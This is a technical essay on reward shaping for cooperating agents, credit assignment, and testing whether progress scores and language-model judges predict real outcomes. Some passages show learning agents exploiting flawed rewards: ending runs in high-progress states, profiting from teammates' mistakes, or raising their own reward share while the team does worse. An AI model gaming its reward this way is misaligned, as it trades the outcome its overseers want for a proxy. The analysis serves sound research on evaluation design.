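It is easy to forget to deduct the final state's potential. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that in practice, training runs are cut off after a fixed number of timesteps, so the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ stays in the return. Because the agent's actions affect the last state, it can gain by ending in a state with high progress instead of one with high utility. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero, including the state in which time runs out. With this remedy and no discount, cooks who run out of time with three of the four recipe steps finished lose 0.75 at the last timestep.

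*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) shows that this gives all runs that miss the goal the same return if reaching the goal is the only source of reward. A team that almost finished the soup does no better in total than a team that never touched the pumpkin. Many developers will dislike this, because telling failed runs apart was a main reason for measuring progress. The paper deliberately keeps the final potential and gives up the guarantee in exchange for a stronger effect on learning speed.

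How much harm this does depends on the weight given to progress. If the developer adds $\lambda$ times the final progress to the utility, the careful plan from before averages $0.2 + 0.8\lambda$ and the fast plan $0.5 + 0.5\lambda$, so the fast plan stays ahead as long as $\lambda$ is below 1. Keeping the true reward and giving progress a small weight is therefore much safer than using progress alone, but the safe weight differs from task to task and nobody knows it beforehand. Another option is to reward progress early and phase it out. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes PIES, a method that shrinks the extra reward during training until it no longer affects which policy is best. This seems sensible for a team that almost never succeeds at first.

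### Teams can settle on a different plan

When several agents are learning, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The usual target is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. If all agents share one reward, the best joint plan is an equilibrium, but bad plans can also be equilibria. For example, if Alice never slices anything and Bob never comes to the counter, neither can produce a soup by changing alone.

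Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping does not change a game's equilibria. If the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent's shaped return is its ordinary return minus its starting potential, so its best responses stay the same. The agents may have different potentials, and some may have none. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also proved the converse, that any added reward that is not potential-based can change the equilibria in some game.

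But the agents may reach a different equilibrium, because shaping changes what they try while learning. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a game for two agents, each with two actions. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, the agents get 10 if they then pick the same action and −10 if they don't. The researchers ran 100 repetitions of 100,000 episodes with each kind of extra reward.

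| Extra reward | Result of training |
|---|---|
| none | the best plan, worth 10, in 72% of cases |
| potential that favours matching | the best plan in 100% of cases |
| potential that favours mismatching | the safe plan, worth 9 |
| fixed bonus for mismatching, not in the shaping form | the mismatched plan, worth −10 |

The misleading potential could not make the agents mismatch in the long run, because mismatching was never an equilibrium, but it did deter them from taking the risky route. The fixed bonus changed the game itself. It gave 10 for entering the risky route and 30 for reaching the mismatch, so a mismatch was worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 and a match only 10 + 10 = 20. Potential-based shaping therefore prevents a team from learning behavior that was never stable, but a poor progress measure can still reduce the team's utility. Here the team lost one point out of ten, and it would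 have lost more in a game with a worse safe option.

Good shaping also sped up learning. After 2,000 episodes, agents with the helpful potential were already more likely to play the best plan than unshaped agents ever became.

The team theorem requires each agent to receive the whole change in its potential, including changes that its teammates cause. Suppose both cooks' potential counts clean dishes on the counter, and there is no discount. Alice brings a dish, Bob delivers it empty and it disappears, and Alice brings another. If each cook is rewarded only for changes made by that cook's own actions, Alice gains 1 for every dish and Bob loses 1 for every mistake. The team's increments still telescope, but Alice's own rewards don't, so she gains by not telling Bob that the soup isn't ready. If both cooks receive every change, Bob's mistake reduces Alice's reward as much as his own. TES avoids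 this problem because each cook's history includes only that cook's own actions.

### Combining progress with difference rewards

Giving every agent the whole change keeps the incentives right but doesn't separate one agent's contribution from another's. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combines shaping with difference rewards in two ways. Here $G$ is the team's reward, and $G(s_{-i})$ is the reward the team would get in state $s$ without agent $i$'s contribution.

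The first method, *Counterfactual as Potential* (CaP), uses that counterfactual as the potential:

$$r_i = G + \gamma\,G(s'_{-i}) - G(s_{-i})$$

This keeps the equilibria of the team's own reward, and nobody has to design a progress measure. The second method, DRiP, starts from the difference reward $D_i$ and adds an ordinary progress measure in the shaping form:

$$r_i = D_i + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

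DRiP preserves only the equilibria of the difference reward. In a task with a single decision, the alignment condition for difference rewards makes these the same as the team reward's equilibria. Over several timesteps the two may differ, because the subtracted term depends on the state, which the agent's earlier actions helped produce. Devlin and colleagues accept that difference rewards must change the equilibria in some tasks, and recommend CaP to developers who need a guarantee that the team's equilibria are preserved.

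DRiP gave the better results. In one test, 100 agents chose among five sections of a beach, each of which was most valuable with seven visitors, so the best solution was to crowd the surplus agents into one section. DRiP reached a stable result 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone, but its potential directed each agent to a particular section and so contained most of the solution. A second test, in which four agents had to observe points of interest on a large grid, is more persuasive because the potential only encouraged them to leave the centre, where they had started. DRiP's joint policy was 196% better than that of difference rewards alone. CaP beat the plain team reward in both tests. On the beach, a potential that attracted agents to overcrowded sections lowered final performance, even with DRiP.

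CaP's potential for an agent changes whenever its teammates behave differently. The guarantee still holds as long as the method computes the potential when the agent enters a state and reuses that number when the agent leaves. The same condition applies to progress scores from a language model. If the model rates a state at 0.5 after one action and at 0.6 before the next, the cooks lose 0.1 even though the state hasn't changed. Storing the first rating avoids this and halves the number of queries.

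### Dividing the final reward instead of adding to it

A developer may prefer to break up the true reward and hand it out along the way. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, do this for teams that get a single reward $R$ at the end of a run. A trained model divides the reward first among timesteps and then among agents:

$$r_{i,t} = w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\; w^{\text{time}}_{t}\; R$$

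The time weights add up to 1 over the run and the agent weights add up to 1 at each timestep, so the pieces add up to $R$. The model receives the outcome of the run as input before it divides the reward. In three scenarios of a football simulation and three of a battle game, TAR² learned faster and reached higher rewards than earlier methods of this kind. Training became unstable without the rule that the pieces must add up to $R$.

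Kapoor and colleagues claim that TAR² preserves the best policies, because it is a form of potential-based shaping, and that it preserves the direction of each training update. Neither claim follows from their proofs. Their potential for agent $i$ at time $t$ is $R$, the outcome of the whole run, multiplied by the share of it that the agent has received so far. Two runs that pass through the same state with the same history can therefore have different potentials there, but the theorem on potential-based shaping requires a potential that is fixed once the state or history is known. The potential also isn't zero at the end of the run, where it equals the agent's full share of the reward.

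In the proof, each agent gets the original reward plus its pieces, or $(1 + q)R$, where $q$ is its total share, so an agent can gain by raising its share even when the team does worse. Suppose Alice can work in a way that always produces a soup worth 1 and gives her a share of 0.3, or in a showier way that succeeds 90% of the time and gives her a share of 0.6. Her average reward is 1.3 for the first and $0.9 \times 1.6 = 1.44$ for the second. She would choose the second, although it lowers the team's average reward from 1 to 0.9. The claim about training updates likewise fails because it treats the share as a fixed scaling factor, when the share varies from run to run and Alice can influence it.

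An earlier version, *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, makes a narrower claim at one point, that some ways of dividing the reward preserve the best policies, and this is true. One way is to give each agent the same share in every run, so that its reward is a fixed multiple of $R$. Dividing $R$ only over time also works when there is no discount, provided every agent receives the full amount assigned to each timestep, because each agent's total is then $R$. The problem comes from dividing the reward between agents, which is the part the method adds. The method's good test results may mean that the learned shares vary too little to do harm, or that the benefit of faster feedback outweighs the harm.

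### When the largest increment is a good choice

Besides using the increments as rewards for learning, a developer can use them directly, by having the team always take the available action with the largest increment. Computer scientists call this a *greedy* choice. It is optimal if the progress measure is the value under perfect play, because the best action is by definition the one that leads to the highest value. Greedy choice by ITES also works when each cook has a single complete list, because it reproduces the list. In both cases somebody has already done the planning and built it into the measure.

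Without a measure that looks ahead, greedy choice can still do well if actions have *diminishing returns*. Let $f(S)$ be the value of having done the set of actions $S$. Returns diminish if an action never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it:

$$f(A \cup \{e\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{e\}) - f(B) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B \text{ and } e \notin B$$

The more ground a team has already searched, the less new ground each further search is likely to add. Suppose the team can search two of three zones, which cover cells 1 to 3, cells 4 to 6, and cells 2 to 5. Choosing greedily, the team searches the third zone first because it has the most cells, four. Either of the other zones then adds only one more, for a total of five, while the first two zones together would have covered all six.

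A theorem from 1978 limits this loss. If the team may pick $k$ actions, greedy choice achieves at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{k}$$

of the best possible value. That is 75% for two picks, 68% for four and 64% for sixteen, and it never falls below $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%.

At any point, adding all $k$ actions of the best set would close the gap between the current value and the best value. By diminishing returns, the increments from adding each one alone sum to at least that gap, so at least one action closes at least $1/k$ of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. Each pick therefore leaves at most $1 - 1/k$ of the gap, and after $k$ picks at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the original gap remains. A team that makes $5k$ greedy picks gets more than 99% of the value that the best $k$ actions could achieve.

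The guarantee has several conditions besides diminishing returns. Doing nothing must have a value of zero, and an extra action must never lower the value. The number of picks must be the only restriction, so every action has to be available at any time and the order must not matter. The increments have to be exact, and the picks have to come one after another. If Alice and Bob choose at the same moment, both may go for the same zone, because each counts the zone's full increment. They can avoid this by choosing in turn and announcing their choices.

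A recipe breaks these conditions because its steps depend on each other, so a step can add more value once others are done. Suppose the team has time for two more actions. Slicing the pumpkin and bringing a dish are each worth 0 alone, but together they complete a soup worth 1. Two garnishes are worth 0.1 each. Greedy choice adds both garnishes and ends with 0.2. If the garnishes were worth 0.001 each, it would still choose them and end with 0.002, so it guarantees no minimum percentage of the best possible value. Order also matters in a recipe, and most actions aren't available until others are done.

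The team can get around this by choosing among larger units. If it treats a complete soup as one item, no item depends on another, and a third pumpkin soup probably adds less than the second did. The team can then choose dishes greedily and follow a plan or a reference sequence to make each one. The dishes should take about the same time to make, because the guarantee assumes a limit on the number of items, not on the total time.

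### A checklist for putting progress in place of utility

The conditions depend on what the increments are for.

1. To rank finished runs by their total, start all runs from the same progress, don't discount, and count losses in full. Then look for failed runs that end with more progress than successful ones. A single such run is enough to show that the ranking is unreliable.

2. To compare teams or policies by their average total, check in addition that utility is a straight-line function of final progress. The easiest way to ensure this is to replace the last progress value with the utility itself.

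3. To train on increments alone, meet the conditions for comparing averages and give every agent the whole team's increments. Paying agents only for their own actions lets them profit from a teammate's mistakes.

4. To add progress to the true reward without changing which policies are best, use the discount times new progress minus old progress, with the same discount as in training. Set progress to zero at the end of every run, including runs that time out. Rate each state once and reuse the rating.

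5. If the team almost always fails and needs credit for partial work, keep the true reward, give final progress a small weight, and reduce that weight to zero as the team improves.

6. In a team, also train once without the progress reward and compare the utility of the results. The theorem rules out new equilibria, but the team may still settle on a worse one than it would have found by itself.

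7. To choose actions by their increments, use a measure that looks ahead, or confirm that the actions have diminishing returns. A quick test is to find two actions that the task needs together and score each without the other. If both get 0, greedy choice will pass them over.

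## Testing whether progress scores track real outcomes

A progress score can fail several conditions on that checklist and still track real outcomes well. To find out whether it does, a developer has to compare scores with outcomes over many runs.

### What a substitute has to prove

Medical researchers have the same problem when they use a quick measurement, such as blood pressure, in place of an outcome that takes years to appear, such as a heart attack. The substitute has to predict the outcome. Psychologists add a second requirement, that a new measure should improve on predictions from what is already known. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, apply this second requirement to agents. A developer already knows whether the visible result looks right and what the run cost. If $E$ is the outcome that matters, $T$ the visible result, $C$ the cost and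 $S$ the score, the added value of the score is

$$\Delta(S) = m(E \mid T, C, S) - m(E \mid T, C)$$

where $m$ measures how well the information after the bar predicts $E$. A score can rise and fall with success and still add nothing. A judge that gives high marks whenever a run ends with a full dish only repeats the visible result.

Grading only an agent's final reply can also overstate success. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents that work in business software. For four systems, the success rate based on the final reply alone was 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points higher than under a strict standard that also checked the agent's actions and the records it left behind.

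Many comparisons of agents do not measure outcomes. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) examines 94 records from 42 studies. Most of the records are comparisons in which researchers replaced one decision-making part of an agent. Researchers ran the agents and compared how well they did the task in only 33 records, and only 14 of those give a measure of uncertainty for the difference. These proportions may not hold for the field because Zhang and Chang did not choose the records at random. They kept 58 from an earlier audit and added 30 to check claims in drafts of their review.

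### Equal progress, unequal success

Two of the benchmarks described earlier publish both progress and success, which allows a rough test of whether one tracks the other. Sun and colleagues report Progress Completeness, the average of the two cooks' final TES. Shu and colleagues report partial success, the share of a task's checks that the team passed.

| Test | Model | Progress (out of 100) | Full success |
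|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-Overcooked, level 4 | GPT-4o | 44.42 | 34% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 45.04 | 6.18% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 50.01 | 22% |
| AgentWorld, main tasks | GPT-5 Mini | 62.6 | 36% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.7 | 45% |
| AgentWorld, extra tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | 61.3 | 24% |
| | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 52.5 | 36% |

The three models tested in the kitchen date from the second half of 2024, and GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash date from 2025, so the table provides little evidence of what current models can do. It is still useful for comparing the two measures.

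Llama scored slightly higher on progress than GPT-4o but succeeded about a fifth as often. Each model had 50 runs at this level, so GPT-4o succeeded 17 times and Llama about three times (its 6.18% success rate isn't exactly possible with 50 runs). Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The other pairs are weaker evidence because luck could explain part of their gaps. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 11 times to GPT-4o's 17, and the gaps in AgentWorld are 9 and 12 tasks out of 100.

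Progress was more reliable for coarse comparisons. On the easiest dishes, ranking ten of Sun and colleagues' models by progress gave the same order as ranking them by success, apart from one tie. At level 4, five of these models succeeded at least once and had progress scores between 31 and 50, while the other five never succeeded and had scores between 8 and 25. Progress scores did not separate the models near the top.

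Such gaps arise because a progress score gives credit for each completed step, while success requires all of them. In an example from *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026), an agent passes three of four checkpoints but fails the task because it gets a film director's birth year wrong. If a task has nine necessary steps and a team has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, the team succeeds in 39% of runs. At 80% per step, it succeeds in 13%.

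It also matters where in the task a team fails. Bob's list for the pumpkin soup has nine actions, and the last two are filling the dish and delivering it. Suppose one team always fills the dish but delivers it in only one run out of ten, while another completes all nine actions in half of its runs and none in the other half. On average, the first team completes 90% of Bob's actions but succeeds in 10% of its runs, while the second completes 50% and succeeds in 50%.

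In both benchmarks, greater progress in failed runs seems to have made up for fewer successes. Shu and colleagues count a successful task as 100% partial success, so we can work out how far the failed runs got. GPT-5 Mini's failed runs passed about 42% of their checks and Claude Haiku 4.5's about 32%, a difference that made up for GPT-5 Mini's fewer successes. In the kitchen benchmark, if we assume that successful runs had an average progress of 85, GPT-4o's failed runs averaged about 24 and Llama's about 42, so Llama typically failed with a dish about half finished. Lack of time doesn't explain these unfinished dishes, because Llama's success on harder dishes hardly improved when Sun and colleagues raised the time limit from 1.5 to 2 times the shortest possible time.

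The choice of checks can widen or hide the gap between partial and full success. Shu and colleagues give the example of a check that every agent is still alive, which is true before any agent acts. The magic staff task has only one check, whether the staff exists, so partial and full success are identical for that task.

Newer models show a similar mismatch on a different measure. *DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) had a single model control both cooks in 20 simulated kitchens, and counted a command as valid if it was possible and aimed at the right place. GPT-6 Astra had the highest share of valid commands (84.7%) and completed the most orders (35.0%). Claude Opus 5 came third of five on valid commands, with 70.6%, but completed only 8.8% of orders. Qwen3.8-27B completed 12.5% with 55.1% valid commands. These two models completed only seven and ten dishes respectively, with one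 run per kitchen, so their ranking could easily change. But a valid command can still be a poor choice, such as chopping the right ingredient on a board that a more urgent order needs.

### What a judge adds to the visible result and the cost

Yan and colleagues ran the full test on agents that write software tests. Each agent received a copy of a Python project with an unfixed bug and had to write a test that would fail because of that bug. Three small Qwen3 models did 1,255 runs on 158 tasks from seven projects.

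The visible result was whether the agent's test ran and whether it failed on the faulty code. In 722 runs it did both. But a test can fail for the wrong reason, such as a mistake in the test itself, so the researchers reran each test with the real fix, which they had hidden from the agent and the judge. A good test had to pass once the bug was fixed, pass again when repeated, and still fail after an unrelated change to the code. Only 208 of the 722 tests (29%) met this standard.

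Language-model judges read each run and rated five qualities of the work from 1 to 5, including how specific the test was to the bug, and the score was the average of these ratings. Yan and colleagues then predicted the hidden outcome from the visible result and the cost, with and without this score. They fitted the formula for each prediction without data from the project being predicted.

They evaluated the predictions by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good run has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

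| Judge | AUC of the score alone | Added to visible result and cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.642 | +0.014 | −0.011 to 0.050 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.676 | +0.020 | −0.014 to 0.060 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.665 | +0.023 | −0.006 to 0.065 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 0.700 | +0.018 | −0.012 to 0.057 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.728 | +0.050 | 0.013 to 0.095 |

The visible result and cost alone had an AUC of 0.826, and adding the largest judge raised it to 0.876. That means about five more of every 100 pairs of a good and a bad run were ranked correctly. The four smaller judges added nothing distinguishable from zero, though they may have added a little, because the researchers had shown that their method reliably detects only gains of about 0.024 or more. On the same runs, the largest judge beat each of the others by 0.027 to 0.036.

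A judge from another family, Gemma-3-27B, added 0.049, so the result isn't specific to one model. But all these judges are open models from 2025, and stronger models might add more.

Yan and colleagues also tried eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran a test. With these in the prediction, the largest judge added only 0.020, and they conclude that counting recovers most of what the judge contributes. The AUCs themselves don't support this conclusion:

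| Already known | AUC without the judge | AUC with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Visible result | 0.668 | 0.820 |
| Visible result and cost | 0.826 | 0.876 |
| Visible result, cost and counts | 0.827 | 0.847 |

Without a judge, adding the counts raised the AUC from 0.826 by only 0.001. The increase should have been much larger if the counts contained most of the judge's information. The judge's contribution shrank because the prediction that used everything was worse than the one that left out the counts. This can happen when patterns learned from some projects don't hold in the next. Counts are easy to log, but these results don't show that they can replace a judge.

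The judge's scores were most useful when the visible test result was least informative. Among the 722 tests that ran and failed, 42.0% of those with above-median scores were good, compared with 17.2% of the rest. The scores improved predictions by 0.110 for the weakest agent, but by only 0.020 and 0.012 for the other two. Because 91% of the good tests came from two projects, it is uncertain how well the result would hold for new projects.

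*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) predicted the success of customer-service agents from the underlying model's benchmark score and the complexity of the task. Adding estimates of the model's abilities, taken from its runs on other tasks, lowered the AUC from 0.734 to 0.715. With only six models the drop may be noise, but the added estimates did not improve the predictions.

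### From whole runs to single actions

Yan and colleagues gave each single-agent run one score, so they didn't test whether a score can identify a useful action or divide credit correctly between Alice and Bob.

A test on whole runs can't show whether each action got the right credit. Increments add up to the run's total, so the total and its AUC would stay the same if a faulty measure moved credit from cutting the pumpkin to fetching the spare one, or from Alice to Bob. The critics in FLARE had this kind of fault, since they predicted the team's return well but greatly overstated the effect of single actions.

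*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tried to test single steps by replay. Each agent worked alone to find which files in a program needed changing. The researchers restored runs at 190 points across 38 tasks and ran 1,901 continuations. They scored each stretch of a run by the change in the expected share of the right files found. The effects were too weak to locate with that many continuations.

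He and colleagues also found that judges systematically blamed different steps when they could see what happened later. The researchers regard this as a bias, because later events are partly consequences of the step being judged. But they had no reliable reference for which steps were at fault, and in the household tasks described earlier, seeing the whole episode made a judge's scores more accurate. Judges that use hindsight therefore need checking, but this finding isn't enough to rule them out.

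There is even less evidence for teams. Sun and colleagues don't compare an action's ITES with what would have happened to the dish without that action. Shu and colleagues checked their causal tracing against a person's labels and other judges, but not against reruns. Both scores may still be good guides to single actions.

### Diagnosis and training

Supporters of progress scores can reply that the scores are mainly for diagnosing failures, not ranking systems. Even a crude score can show that one failing team stops at the chopping board while another forgets to deliver, and those failures need different fixes.

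Yan and colleagues' results partly support this reply. When they used predictions to discard half the runs, they kept 97.1% of the good tests with the judge's score and 93.3% without it. A score based on only the first four actions added 0.061 to the AUC, which could give a developer an early warning. But the score did little to help choose the best of several attempts at the same task or decide whether to retry.

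A diagnosis also has to be tested by whether acting on it improves the outcome. Zhang and Chang discuss Outcome Monitors, a study in which a system warned agents of faults and told them how to recover. More tasks succeeded, but when the researchers moved the same number of warnings to other points in the runs, they found no detectable difference (0.88 percentage points, with an interval from −4.39 to 6.14). The recovery advice seems to have helped, but the researchers found no evidence that detecting the right moment did.

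Training results also vary. Judged contributions improved training in the household and shopping tasks described earlier. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents to operate a computer. Adding a score for each step to the reward for the whole run changed one model's test success by −1.7, +1.5 and −10.0 percentage points in three sets of tasks. A score that helps train one kind of agent may not help another, so a developer has to compare the trained agents' success with and without it.

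### Running the test on your own team

1. Choose the outcome before looking at any scores. Measure it with something the agents and the judge can't see, such as a hidden check of the final records.

2. Collect runs on many different tasks, with several runs of each and plenty of both successes and failures. A few dozen runs are unlikely to be enough, since Yan and colleagues had 208 good outcomes and could still miss small effects.

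3. Record the visible result, the cost and a few simple counts for every run. Then compute the progress score without revealing the result to the judge. In Yan and colleagues' test, telling the largest judge the visible result raised the AUC of its score alone from 0.728 to 0.831, although the developer already had that information.

4. Predict the outcome with and without the score, on tasks left out of the fitting. Report both AUCs as well as the difference. To estimate the uncertainty, resample whole tasks, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

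5. Look separately at runs with the same visible result, and at pairs of runs on the same task. A score that only separates easy tasks from hard ones will do badly on the pairs.

6. To test scores for single actions, draw 200 high-scoring and 200 low-scoring actions from as many runs as possible, with both groups spread evenly over the agents. Replay each moment twice, once with the action and once with a fixed alternative. This takes 800 continuations. For a yes-or-no outcome, the gap between the two groups' average effects has a standard error of at most about 0.07 if the actions come from separate runs. That is precise enough to detect a gap of 0.2, although it can't show whether any one score is right.

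7. Finally, use the scores for the decision they are meant to support. If the plan is to remove low-scoring actions, also remove the same number at random in a comparison group. The scores are useful for that purpose if the first group does better on the hidden outcome.
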